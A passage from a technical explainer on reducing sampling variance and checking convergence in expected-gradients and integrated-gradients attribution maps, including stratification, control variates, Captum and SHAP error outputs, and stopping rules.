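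A wrong guess can increase the variance, though. If the steep stretch were in the last tenth of the path, placing half of the draws at random in the first tenth would nearly double the variance. We would need to know fairly well how the gradient changes along the path, and this can differ between features. In the experiments of Bettencourt and colleagues, importance sampling reduced the variance by about as much as 20% more computation would have. Importance sampling and stratification together added about 25% to the gain from reusing the rendered views.

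### Spreading the baselines evenly

Using every background row equally often leaves only the variance W around the average for that set of rows. In the running example, W is 9/135 per draw.

When a baseline gets several draws, spreading them along the path can reduce the variance further. If 50 evenly spread baselines get four draws each, one from each quarter of the path, the remaining variance in the running example falls by another factor of 16, because the single-draw value changes at a constant rate along each path. The standard error for estimating the average over those 50 baselines is then 0.005.

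With 50,000 rows and 200 draws, most rows go unused, so we need to group them. We could group them by class or by cluster and give each group draws in proportion to its size. Only the variation within the groups then remains. A few groups can be enough when the baselines differ in one main respect. In the running example, splitting the baselines into halves removes 70% of the baseline effect, and quarters remove 92%. Photographs differ in many ways at once, so stratifying by class would hardly help for a corner pixel, whose colour depends little on whether the picture shows a dog.

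We can also sort the background rows by the model's output, f(x'). By completeness, the attributions for a baseline x' add up to f(x) − f(x'), so the baseline effect on this total depends only on f(x'). We cut the sorted list into N equal blocks and pick one random row from each. This removes nearly all of the baseline effect from the total, and some of it from features whose attributions rise and fall with the total. Sorting requires one forward pass per row, and we can reuse the sorted list for every input as long as we explain the same output.

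Equal blocks also avoid a rounding problem. With a budget of 200 draws, a cluster with 0.3% of the rows would be allotted 0.6 of a draw. Dai and Koczor bound the effect of such rounding and find it negligible in their simulations.

If every group gets the same number of draws, a plain average gives small groups too much weight. Suppose 10% of a background set are intensive care patients and the rest are patients at routine check-ups. With 100 draws from each group, the intensive care patients count for half of the result instead of a tenth. To correct this, we would have to average each group separately and then weight the two averages by 10% and 90%.

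With such weights, Neyman allocation is the most efficient. It gives each group draws in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. But a group may have a high standard deviation for one feature and a low one for another, and all features share the same draws. Proportional allocation is safer for a whole attribution map because it can't increase the variance of any feature's attribution.

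### The saving measured on expected gradients

Baniecki and colleagues choose the background rows with kernel thinning, an algorithm that searches for a small subset of the data that resembles the whole. The measure of resemblance is the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference, across a family of smooth functions, between a function's average over the subset and its average over all the data. If the integrated gradients value is close to a smooth function of the baseline, its average over the subset should be close to its average over all the data.

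They tested this on neural networks trained on 18 datasets. From n rows of validation data they selected √n rows, either by thinning or at random, and compared the resulting attributions with those from the full validation data. They repeated the selection 33 times. The third column of the table gives their results. The last column uses the 1/√N rule to convert the error reduction into the number of random rows that one thinned row replaces.

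| Dataset | Images | Reduction in error from thinning | Random rows per thinned row |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 35% | 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 40% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 21% | 1.6 |

The first two rows agree with the two- to threefold saving that Baniecki and colleagues report, but the 1/√N rule implies a smaller saving for CIFAR-10. The thinning itself took less than a second for 20,000 rows of tabular data and 5 to 10 seconds for sets of up to 50,000 texts or photographs. Baniecki and colleagues first reduced each text or photograph to 512 or 768 numbers.

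Their proofs cover methods that replace some of an input's features with background values and average the model's output. Expected gradients works differently, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments. The experiments compare background sets of the same size. To save gradient evaluations, one would use each thinned row once, or a fixed number of times. Thinning 50,000 rows to 224 before drawing 200 baselines at random doesn't make the draws any less noisy.

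Choosing rows by clustering did worse than thinning, and often worse than random selection. This matches what Hwang and colleagues found with k-means and KernelSHAP. A cluster centre is a typical member of its group, so a set of centres leaves out the unusual rows. Stratifying by cluster avoids this problem because it picks members at random and gives every row the same chance of selection.

### Spreading both at once

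Latin hypercube sampling stratifies several quantities at once and matches their strata at random. For expected gradients, we cut the sorted list of baselines into N blocks and the path into N slices, shuffle the slices, and pair each block with one slice. The main effects of the baseline and the path position then average out, which leaves only their interaction as a source of variance.

In the running example, this reduces the variance per draw to about 4/135. With 200 draws, the standard error is 0.012 instead of 0.028. Getting the same standard error with independent draws would take 1,050 draws.

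The usual error estimate no longer works, because the standard deviation of the 200 values divided by √200 is still about 0.028. We can get a correct estimate by splitting the budget into several separately randomised batches and measuring how much the batch averages differ.

Arranging the draws better also can't make up for a background set that is too small. With 100 random background rows and 1,500 draws, Latin hypercube sampling reduces the running example's error, measured against the whole population, only from 4.7% to 4.5%.

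To reduce the variance from the interaction as well, we have to spread the draws over the combinations of baseline and α. With 196 draws, we could divide the square of possible pairs (x', α) into 14 × 14 cells and pick one random point in each. In the running example, the standard error would be about 0.0024, 12 times smaller than with independent draws. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods also aim to cover the combinations, but they place the points by a rule that leaves fewer gaps than random draws would, often with some randomness added to avoid bias.

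This works so well because the running example has only one feature. For an image, a full grid over the pixel values would again need far too many points. In *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) compared these designs, mostly with 1,024 samples, on the different problem of estimating gradients for programs that have no useful gradient, such as sorting. Grids with one random point per cell usually had the lowest variance where the dimension was small enough to allow them, and Latin hypercube sampling came next.

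They also report that the variance on such grids in n dimensions falls as 1/N^(1 + 2/n). The variance of ordinary sampling falls as 1/N, so the grid reduces variance by a further factor of N^(2/n), which is N when n = 2 but close to 1 when n = 100. They compare the grid's variance with a rate of 1/√N, which is the rate for ordinary sampling's standard error, and this makes the grid look much better even when n is large.

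The standard error bound for quasi-Monte Carlo points has a similar limit. Taylor and Pardo (2025), in *Stochastic Quadrature Rules for Solving PDEs using Neural Networks*, give it as (ln N)^d/N in d dimensions and say that beating ordinary sampling takes far more than 2^d points. For d = 10, the bound stays below 1/√N only once N exceeds around 10³⁹. The actual error is often smaller than the bound, especially when only a few dimensions matter, but Taylor and Pardo's own problems had only one to three dimensions.

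Sorting the background set into a list reduces the problem to two dimensions, the position in the list and α. But neighbouring images in the list can still be very different, so the value of a single draw can change sharply from one position to the next. A grid over these two dimensions can only remove the part of the variance that the sorting explains.

### Antithetic pairs

An antithetic pair is two draws chosen so that their errors tend to have opposite signs. For α, the natural partner is 1 − α, so if one point falls near the steep end of the path, the other falls near the shallow end.

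If we use both points with the same baseline, the average of the two values in the running example is exactly 1 − x'², the correct integrated gradients value for that baseline. But this takes two gradient evaluations and samples only one baseline, so the variance per gradient evaluation is 2 × 12/135 = 24/135, which is worse than the 21/135 of independent draws. For a linear model, it would be twice as high as with independent draws.

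When each point has its own baseline, the two points in a pair share only the α effect. In the running example this effect is linear in α, so it cancels exactly and leaves 16/135, which is as good as stratified α.

Pairing α with 1 − α is less reliable for other models. In the saturating example with the steep stretch at the start of the path, it reduces the variance by only 10%. If the steep stretch were in the middle, α and 1 − α would both fall inside it or both fall outside it, and the variance would nearly double. Stratification doesn't depend on the shape of the α effect in this way.

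The next table compares the designs by the number of independent draws that would be as precise as 200 draws of each.

| Design with 200 draws | Variance per draw in the running example | Independent draws, running example | Independent draws, saturating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21/135 | 200 | 200 |
| Pairs α and 1 − α, shared baseline | 24/135 | 175 | 222 |
| Pairs α and 1 − α, two baselines | 16/135 | 262 | 222 |
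| Stratified α | 16/135 | 262 | 1,820 |
| Stratified baselines | 9/135 | 467 | 202 |
| Latin hypercube | 4/135 | 1,050 | 2,020 |

Once α is stratified, antithetic pairs reduce variance little further. Petersen and colleagues found the same for their estimator. Antithetic samples helped plain random sampling when used without other variance reduction, but made the more evenly spread designs worse.

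Pairs are much more useful when the baselines are the input plus Gaussian noise. The noise in each draw then comes mainly from the term −ε_i ∂f/∂x_i, which changes sign with ε. If we use x + ε and x − ε as a pair of baselines, this term cancels and only the effect of curvature remains. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, with the same α for both baselines, the average of a pair is

−2(1 − α)ε²

Its mean is −σ² and its standard deviation is √3 σ², so the relative error no longer depends on σ. A standard error of 10% requires 300 pairs, or 600 gradient evaluations. Without pairs, the same precision required 40,300 draws for σ = 0.1 and about four million for σ = 0.01. Giving each baseline in the pair its own α reduces the 600 evaluations to 500.

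Pairing also fixes the problem with ReLU networks when the noise is too small to reach a jump in the gradient. Every pair then gives exactly zero, which is the right answer for a pixel well inside the allowed range. For a black pixel, one baseline in the pair would be darker than black, and if the software clips that value to zero, the two samples don't fully cancel.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) combines stratified and antithetic sampling in training a robot. Each training example gets noise at several levels, one from each slice of the noise-level distribution, and neighbouring slices use the same noise with opposite signs. The noise is Gaussian, so −ε is as likely as ε. In expected gradients on images, the baselines are training images. Reflecting a photograph x' around the input x gives 2x − x', which is usually not a photograph, so using it as a baseline would change the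 quantity being estimated.

### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity that we can compute for every draw and whose exact mean we know. If a draw makes it too high, the attribution is probably off as well, and we can correct for that. Completeness provides one for expected gradients:

C = Σ_i G_i(x', α) − [f(x) − f(x')]

For a fixed baseline x', the sum of the single-draw values averages to f(x) − f(x') over the path, so C has a mean of zero. We already have the gradient, so computing C requires only the outputs f(x) and f(x'). This takes one forward pass for x and one for each baseline, and we can reuse the baselines' outputs for later inputs.

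We then replace each single-draw value G_i by

G_i − c_i C, with c_i = Cov(G_i, C)/Var(C)

The correction has a mean of zero for any fixed c_i, so the estimate stays unbiased. With the best c_i, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between G_i and C. In practice, we have to estimate the best c_i. Using the same draws adds a small bias that disappears as N grows, and using a separate pilot sample avoids this bias.

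C averages to zero for every baseline, so it can remove only the noise that comes from the position on the path. How much it removes depends on whether the features' gradients rise and fall together. If each feature in the saturating example always has the same share of the total slope, the correction removes all of W, and the standard error with 200 draws falls from 22% to 2.4%. If instead d features have equally large but unrelated noise along the path, the correction removes only 1/d of each feature's W, which is negligible for an image. Real networks should fall between these extremes, and ρ is easy to estimate from a pilot run.

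The best coefficients c_i add up to 1, so the corrected attributions sum to the average change in output over the sampled baselines. Matching this total is therefore no longer evidence that the individual attributions have converged.

The baseline's own value of the feature, x'_i, minus its mean over the background set, is a control variate for the baseline effect that takes even less compute, because it needs no forward passes. For a linear model it removes all of the noise. In the running example it removes 54% of the variance, because 1 − x'² is close to a straight line. It will remove less variance for a pixel whose effect depends mostly on the rest of the image.

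The measured effect of control variates on a related method varies widely. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) approximate the model near the input with a linear or quadratic function, whose Shapley values they can calculate directly. They estimate Shapley values for both the model and the approximation from the same random feature combinations, then use the error in the approximation's estimate to correct the model's. For each of 40 inputs per dataset and model, they repeated the estimation 50 times with and without the correction.

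The table shows the range over the four versions of the method, which differ in the sampling algorithm and in whether they treat the features as independent. Each entry is the median reduction for the five most important features, averaged over inputs.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10% to 59% | 9% to 58% | 31% to 56% |
| Bank marketing | 67% to 84% | 8% to 58% | 1% to 18% |
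| Breast cancer | 75% to 94% | 76% to 92% | 14% to 22% |
| Census income | 3% to 71% | −1% to 61% | 2% to 7% |
| German credit | 83% to 94% | 55% to 87% | 14% to 24% |

The correction worked best where a simple function approximates the model well. For neural networks, the low figures come from the versions that treat the features as independent and use a quadratic approximation. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that steep gradients and curvature make that approximation poor. They also found that the correlation estimated from the draws predicted the actual reduction well, so a user can tell in advance whether the correction is worth making.

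These percentages don't apply to expected gradients, where the noise comes from baselines and path positions rather than combinations of features. The two control variates above also differ from theirs. C doesn't rely on an approximation to the model, while x'_i corresponds to their linear approximation.

### Reweighted baselines estimate something else

All the methods so far leave the exact attribution unchanged, apart from thinning, which approximates it with a fixed subset. Other methods give more weight to baselines that seem more suitable. Their results may vary less from run to run, but they estimate a different attribution.

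If we weight each baseline in the running example by its distance from the input, 1 − x', the weighted average converges to 5/6, or 0.833, instead of 0.667. Importance sampling also uses weights, but its weights correct for drawing some baselines more often than others, so the average still converges to 0.667.

Unequal weights also make the sample smaller in effect. If the weights don't depend on how noisy each baseline is, n weighted baselines are only as precise as

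n_eff = (Σ w_k)²/Σ w_k²

equally weighted ones. If one of ten baselines has five times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is 14²/34, or 5.8. In the distance example it is three quarters of the actual number, so 200 draws count as 150.

The weighted method of Tran and colleagues belongs to this group, since its attributions add up to f(x) minus the weighted mean output of the baselines. It also can't use one draw per baseline, because it needs a finished attribution map for every baseline before it can assign a weight. The weight depends on how quickly masking the map's highest-ranked features lowers the model's output.

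Kamalov and colleagues sample baselines uniformly along the path from an original baseline to the input, and report that this reduces the variance from gradient noise by "a factor of 1/3". Averaging over these baselines gives a path integral that weights the gradient at position α by α. If the noise is independent from point to point, this weighting multiplies its variance by the average of α², which is 1/3. But the weighting also shrinks the attribution. For a linear model it halves the attribution, so the noise's standard deviation is 15% larger relative to the attribution than in ordinary integrated gradients.

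## How can one tell whether an attribution map has converged?

We can't measure a map's sampling error directly without the exact attributions. But we know what the attributions should add up to, so the completeness gap is the obvious first check.

### The completeness gap on a grid

For integrated gradients with one baseline, the gap is the difference between the sum of the estimated attributions and f(x) − f(x'). Feng and colleagues prove that on an evenly spaced grid this gap equals the integration error of the summed attributions. Since the single-draw values at position α add up to g′(α), the slope of the output along the path, the estimated attributions add up to

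(1/m) [ g′(1/m) + g′(2/m) + … + g′(1) ]

The exact integral of g′ is f(x) − f(x'), so the gap is the error in integrating g′ numerically. The proof is for the endpoint rule, but the argument works for any rule that uses the same points and weights for every feature.

A large gap therefore proves that some attributions are wrong. A small gap proves much less, because errors in different features can cancel. Take

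f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₁ − x₂)

with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1). Both features equal α along the path, so the last term is zero and the output rises steadily from 0 to 2. The partial derivatives are 1 + α and 1 − α, which always add up to 2.

| Estimate | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Endpoint rule, 2 steps | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
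| Endpoint rule, 20 steps | 1.525 | 0.475 | 2 | 0 |
| One random draw, α = 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

The random draw gives the second feature a fifth of its correct attribution, and the gap is still zero.

A similar case in a trained network appears in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), which extends integrated gradients from input features to the routes that signals take through a network. The paper examines 16,384 routes through one unit of a digit classifier, on 1,012 images of the digit 3. With 8 integration steps, the completeness error for the whole network was already below 1% of the change in output, but for 179 of the images, all 16,384 contributions were exactly zero. With 16 steps, this happened for only 38 images. Presumably the coarser grid had missed a short stretch of the path on which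 the unit was active. The missing contributions may have been small, but the completeness error did not reveal them.

### The gap for random draws

For expected gradients, the attributions should add up to f(x) − E[f(x')]. Computing the mean output E[f(x')] over the background set takes one forward pass per row, and we can reuse that mean for every input we explain.

The gap is now random, and its typical size is the standard error of the total, so a small gap can be due to chance. Suppose we accept a map when the gap is below 5% of the total, as people do for integrated gradients. In the running example, f(x) = x² at x = 1 with uniform baselines, an estimate from five draws passes about 15% of the time, even though its standard error is 26% of the attribution. An estimate from 200 draws has a standard error of 4% and still fails about 23% of the time.

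Comparing the gap with its own standard error makes more sense. To get this error, we add up the values of all features in each draw, take the standard deviation of these sums and divide it by √N. We would expect sampling to produce a gap of up to about two standard errors, so a gap of that size adds little information beyond the standard error itself. A gap of five standard errors suggests a mistake, such as explaining the wrong output or leaving on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

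A small standard error can also mean that the draws missed something. In the saturating example, five draws all miss the steep stretch 59% of the time, and the estimated total and its standard error are then both zero. A second run has the same 59% chance of missing the stretch, in which case it agrees with the first. But the gap then equals the whole change in output, which is the best reason to keep checking it.

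### Captum's deltas

Captum can return a "convergence delta" with the attributions. For GradientShap, it computes one delta per draw, which is the sum of the draw's values over all features minus the difference f(x) − f(x') for that draw's baseline. The previous section used this quantity, C, as a control variate.

Captum computes an attribution and a delta for each draw, then averages the attributions but not the deltas. Three inputs with the default five draws each therefore give 15 deltas.

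For a single draw, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output (the delta) can be large, although Captum's documentation says that the change "must be very close to" the sum. This is because the slope at one random point can be far from the average slope over the whole path. Taking more draws produces more deltas of the same typical size, so waiting for individual deltas to shrink won't work as a test of convergence.

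Captum returns the deltas in order of input, so we can arrange them in one row per input and average each row. We should take the absolute value only after averaging, because an average of absolute deltas doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. Captum also returns deltas when multiply_by_inputs is off, but they can't be used as a check then because completeness no longer applies.

Even the averaged delta contains only part of the error. It compares the attributions with the mean output over the sampled baselines, not over the whole background set:

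gap = average delta + ( E[f(x')] − mean of f over the sampled baselines )

The three draws worked out by hand in the first section have deltas of 0.648, −0.008 and −0.294, which average 0.115, but the estimate was 0.202 too high. The remaining 0.087 of that error came from the choice of baselines, which the deltas don't measure.

The table shows typical sizes for the three earlier cases. The percentages are relative to the exact attribution in the running example, the weight in the linear model, and the mean total in the saturating model.

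| Case | One delta | Average of 5 deltas | Average of 200 deltas | Actual error with 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 39% | 17% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Linear model, one unit-variance feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Saturating model | 316% | 141% | 22% | 22% |

In the linear model every delta is exactly zero, even though the attribution would typically be off by 45% of the weight with Captum's default of five draws. The gap against the full background mean would reveal this error because it includes the variation between baselines.

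### A standard error for every feature

Because the total can hide errors in its parts, we also need a check on each feature. For independent draws we can use the standard error s_i/√N, where s_i is the standard deviation of feature i's single-draw values. (Stratified and other arranged draws need separately randomised batches instead, as the previous section explained.)

SHAP's return_variances option returns the variance of the single-draw values divided by √N, though one has to read the source code to learn this. The result is not one of these standard errors, nor is it the variance of a single draw, s², or the variance of the average, s²/N. It looks like a mistake, since √N is the right divisor for a standard deviation.

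The slip matters in practice. In the running example with 200 draws, SHAP's formula gives 0.0110.

| How the user reads the returned value v | Standard error obtained | Compared with the true 0.028 |
|---|---|---|
| As the variance of the average: √v | 0.105 | 3.8 times too large |
| As the variance of one draw: √(v/N) | 0.0074 | 3.8 times too small |
| As s²/√N: √(v/√N) | 0.028 | Correct |

A user who put v into the planning rule as if it were s² would get a budget 14 times too small.

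The code may change, so it is worth testing the installed version by running it once with 200 draws and once with 800. A single-draw variance would stay about the same, s²/√N would halve, and s²/N would fall to a quarter of its value.

SHAP also holds all the single-draw values in memory before averaging them. In a walk-through of the code, e0hyl stops the program at this point and finds an array of 200 maps for one input with 20,000 × 18 values. Saving that array would take only a small code change and would allow all the checks below without a second run.

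The gap is worth checking first because standard errors, like a pilot run, can't account for rare large values that haven't been sampled yet.

### Comparing two runs

The most direct check is to repeat the explanation with a different random seed. If both runs use the same number of samples, half the difference between them has the same standard deviation as the error of their average. The half-difference for a single feature is a crude measure of error because two runs can agree by chance, but the root-mean-square of the half-differences over a whole map reasonably estimates the typical error.

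If the software saves its draws, we can split 200 independent draws into two halves of 100 and compare those instead of doing a second run.

People often report the correlation between two runs. If the sampling errors are unrelated to the exact attributions, a correlation of r between runs implies a correlation of about √r between one run and the exact map, and about √(2r/(1 + r)) between the average of the two runs and the exact map. With r = 0.8 these are 0.89 and 0.94, so two runs correlate less with each other than either does with the exact map. The ratio r/(1 − r) is proportional to N, the number of draws per run. If two runs of 200 draws have a correlation of 0.8, reaching 0.95 would take about 950 draws per run.

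A comparison of two runs has to use signed attributions. Suppose every exact attribution is zero, but the noise is ten times larger for half of the pixels than for the other half. The signed maps from the two runs are then uncorrelated, but the maps of absolute values have a correlation of about 0.41, because the noisier pixels tend to be large in both. Most software plots absolute values, so two maps of pure noise can appear to agree.

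Rank correlation can also understate convergence. A map's top 10% of pixels could keep the same order in every run, while the other 90% have no effect and land in random order below them. The rank correlation between two runs would then be only 0.27, even though everything a user would care about is stable.

One way to check convergence is top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-ranked features in one run that are also among the k highest in another. The sensible choice of k is the number of features that will be reported, such as three for a letter that gives three reasons for refusing a loan. A low overlap may only mean that several features are nearly tied around place k, so it helps to look at the size of the differences in attribution as well.

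Both runs should use the same background set if the question is whether N is large enough, since a new set would add the error from having too few background rows.

### Doubling until the map stops changing

With a grid, a common approach is to double the number of points until the attributions hardly change. Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, did this for a graph neural network that proposes which gene to switch off in order to change a cell's gene expression. They compared 16 Gauss–Legendre points with 32, and went on to 64 or 128 if necessary. They accepted a result when

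Σ|change| ≤ 0.00001 + 0.001 × Σ|attribution|

and stopped the calculation if 128 points did not achieve this. In the four calculations they tabulate, 32 points were enough for three and the fourth took 64. The network uses smooth activation functions, which suits this kind of grid.

Passigan and Kellis also checked completeness, but they measured the gap against the sum of the absolute attributions. If two features contribute 10 and −9.5, the total is 0.5, so an error of 0.05 is 10% of the total but 0.3% of the absolute sum. A map therefore doesn't fail their check just because its attributions nearly cancel.

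Liu and colleagues compared rankings instead, with 512 steps as the reference. At 64 steps, the top-k overlap was above 0.9 on the vast majority of images for k = 10, 100 and 1,000. They checked completeness on a larger image classifier, a vision transformer. For pill bottles, the error was 1.8% of the change in output at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. At 512 steps it was 0.05% for mailbags but 1.1% for convertibles, so a step count that works for one class may not be enough for another. These figures are for averages over the images in each class, where errors in individual images can partly cancel.

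Doubling the number of points works as a check on a grid because the error shrinks predictably. If the error falls as 1/m, the change from m to 2m points equals the error that remains at 2m. If it falls as 1/m², the change is three times the remaining error. The check fails when both grids miss the same thing. For the 38 digit images whose contributions were all zero at 16 steps, a comparison with 8 steps would probably have shown no change.

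If we add N random draws to an existing N, the average moves by half the difference between the old and new batch averages, so doubling is the two-seed check again. The size of this move is uncorrelated with the error that remains. A small change for one feature therefore doesn't show that its estimate is now good, although it would on a grid.

Doubling the number of samples until the change falls below a tolerance makes a false pass more likely than a single check does, because every doubling is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose that, after the first doubling, a feature's standard error is four times the tolerance. The first change then has a 20% chance of being below the tolerance. If we keep doubling and stop at the first small change, there is an 83% chance that we stop before the standard error has fallen to the tolerance. Adding up the changes over many features reduces the role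 of luck, but by less than it would if each feature had its own draws, since all the features share the same ones.

The thresholds don't transfer either. In the running example, getting the typical change below 0.1% of the attribution would take about 220,000 draws. An accurate reference map is also harder to get. If the error on a grid falls at least as fast as 1/m, going from 64 to 512 steps reduces it to at most about an eighth. The same eightfold increase in random draws leaves 35% of the error.

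For random draws, the standard error is a better stopping criterion than comparing runs or doubling N, which are mainly useful for checking that the standard errors are believable.

### Testing thousands of pixels

Highlighting every pixel whose attribution is more than three standard errors from zero can pick out many pixels by chance. A single value with no true effect passes this test only 0.27% of the time, but a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so about 400 would pass even if none had any effect.

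That figure assumes enough draws to estimate the standard errors accurately. With five draws, a value with no effect exceeds three estimated standard errors about 4% of the time, even if the single-draw values are normally distributed, so about 6,000 values would pass.

Correlation between the errors doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it does change how they are distributed. Because all pixels share the same baselines, one run may produce almost no false positives and the next may produce thousands.

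The multiplier of 5.1 that we used for error margins on a whole map also works as a threshold here. It keeps the chance of even one false positive near 5%, provided the normal approximation holds that far into the tails. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the selected pixels. It ranks the pixels by p-value, the probability of an attribution at least that far from zero if the pixel had no effect. It then selects the largest group of k pixels whose p-values are all at most 0.05 × k/150,528. If it selected 5,000 pixels, the threshold would be about 3.1 standard errors. The guarantee holds for independent errors and some kinds of positive correlation, but the errors in an attribution map may not meet either condition.

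We can also test fewer quantities by summing the attributions over patches. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 sums, and if no patch had any effect, on average only about 0.5 of them would exceed three standard errors. Because the pixels' errors are correlated, we have to sum the pixels within each draw first and then take the standard deviation of those sums. The drawback is that positive and negative attributions within a patch can cancel.

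### A stopping rule from Shapley estimates

A stopping rule should require errors that are small compared with the map as a whole. Passing a significance test doesn't mean that an attribution has converged. With enough draws, even a negligible attribution will be many standard errors from zero, and an important one can be clearly positive and still off by 20%.

The R package shapr, which estimates Shapley values, already has a convergence rule. According to its manual on CRAN, it samples an initial set of feature combinations, estimates the variance of each Shapley value by bootstrapping, and adds more combinations if the variances are too large. It stops when every standard deviation is below t times the range of the Shapley values, with t = 0.02 by default, according to its *general usage* guide. Covert and Lee proposed this criterion for KernelSHAP.

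It carries over to expected gradients with little change:

largest standard error ≤ 0.02 × (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

The estimate is a plain average, so we can use s_i/√N as its standard error without a bootstrap. Suppose a map's attributions run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the largest standard error with 200 draws is 0.05. To reduce that error to the limit of 0.02, we need 200 × (0.05/0.02)² = 1,250 draws.

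A very noisy map will not pass the rule, even though noise widens the range of the estimated attributions. The rule requires the largest and smallest values to be at least 50 standard errors apart, and among 150,528 values of pure noise they are typically only about nine standard errors apart.

The rule is less informative about rankings. If two features both have standard errors at the limit, and their errors are uncorrelated, the difference between their attributions has a standard error of 2.8% of the range. The attributions have to differ by about 5.5% of the range before we can be reasonably sure of their order. If they are closer than that, we can test the differences within each draw, as described for ranking two features.

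Confirming that the top three of ten features are the right three takes 21 comparisons, because each of the three has to rank above each of the other seven. Correcting for them raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.0. In later work on SHAP rankings, Goldwasser and Hooker also use multiple hypothesis testing to verify how many of the top-ranked features are in the right order.

A bootstrap is a simple alternative if we have kept the map from each draw. We sample 200 maps with replacement from the original 200, average them, and note the top three features. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the list changes and requires no new gradient evaluations.

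### Roughness that more draws don't remove

A speckled map may have converged, because the exact attributions can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. In that case, no number of draws will make the map smooth.

We can separate the two by measuring roughness at two budgets. Let R(N) be the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels in a map from N draws. Sampling errors add an amount proportional to 1/N to this, so on average

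R(N) = R_exact + c/N

If R is 10 with 200 draws and 7 with 800, then

R_exact = (4 × 7 − 10)/3 = 6

and 60% of the roughness in the first map belongs to the exact attributions. Running more draws could remove only the other 40%.

The integration path can cause lasting roughness in the map. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) argue that integrated gradients picks up irrelevant gradients along the straight line from baseline to input. They change the path to avoid some of these gradients, which also changes the attribution. Expected gradients averages over many straight lines, which may smooth out some of the roughness, but any that remains in the average is part of its exact value.

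Attribution maps also vary from one trained network to another. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with the random numbers used to start training. Maps from integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad varied too. Averaging over several trained networks reduces this variation, but taking more draws for one network does not.

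The gene model illustrates how much models can disagree even when numerical error is negligible. Passigan and Kellis trained two versions on different but overlapping parts of the data. Both produced a recommendation to switch off a gene called TTK, and the attributions matched the required totals to within about 0.00000002. But the strongest supporting connection contributed 0.420 in one model and 0.150 in the other. Each number is accurate for its own model, but a biologist studying the cell also has to account for the difference between models, which standard errors from the draws don't include.

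Smoothness isn't evidence of convergence either. For a linear model that gives every pixel the same weight, a single draw produces a constant times x − x', the difference between the input photograph and a baseline photograph. The map has clean edges and no speckle, but half of what it shows comes from the baseline, which was chosen at random. Blurring a map before plotting it also hides noise without making the estimate of any pixel more accurate.

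We also can't rely on tests that remove the highest-ranked features and measure the effect on the prediction to tell whether a map has converged. Feng and colleagues ran such tests on their polynomial network, for which they could compute the attributions exactly. Ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points scored almost the same as the exact attributions. This result supports the approximation, but it also suggests that the tests are not sensitive to small numerical errors. Feng and colleagues also point out that exact integration doesn't guarantee an explanation that matches what a person would consider the true reason.

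### A step-by-step check

The following procedure assumes independent draws.

1. Switch off dropout and any other randomness in the model. Compute the output for the input, and the mean output over the whole background set.
2. Take 200 draws in two halves with different seeds. Keep every single-draw map if memory allows. Otherwise, keep running totals of the values and their squares for each half, along with each draw's sum over all features.
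3. Compare the completeness gap with its standard error. If it is more than three standard errors, look for a coding mistake, and then try several times as many draws in case the first ones missed a steep stretch of the path.
4. Divide the largest standard error by the range of the attributions. If the result is above 2%, multiply the number of draws by the square of the excess. At 10%, for example, this means 25 times as many draws.
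5. Check the gap and the standard errors again with the larger budget. Compare the signed maps from the two halves, and compute the top-k overlap for the number of features you plan to report.
6. Before naming a most important feature or highlighting individual pixels, test those particular claims with a threshold that allows for the number of comparisons.
7. If the conclusion should hold for a wider population than the background set, repeat the explanation with new background rows. If it should hold for more than one trained model, repeat it with a retrained one.
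8. Publish the number of draws, the size of the background set, the largest standard error and the top-k overlap along with the map.

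## Why can one draw per step be enough when training on attributions?

Error bars and convergence checks are for explaining a finished model, but Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients mainly for training, where they often took only one draw per example.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, in many small steps. Each step lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. An attribution prior adds a penalty on the model's attributions to that loss:

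total loss = prediction loss + λ × Ω(attributions)

The penalty Ω is small when the attributions look the way the user wants, and λ sets its weight. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used such a penalty to train a detector of toxic comments. Their unpenalised model gave the sentence "I am gay" a 92% probability of being toxic. Penalising the squared attributions of words that name identity groups lowered the probability to 14%.

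Liu and Avci's penalty needs a target value for each word. Erion and colleagues instead penalise relationships between the attributions of different features. For images, they sum the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions, which encourages those attributions to be similar.

### What the penalty costs

The model changes at every step, so the penalty needs new attributions each time. Training also has to differentiate those attributions with respect to θ. They are already gradients, so this means computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes more computation than an ordinary explanation.

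Liu and Avci used integrated gradients with 50 points per path, which increased training time from one minute to 30, the thirtyfold slowdown that Erion and colleagues cite. With 10 points, training took 6 minutes. Both figures come to about 0.6 minutes per point, so a single point would have made training only about 60% longer.

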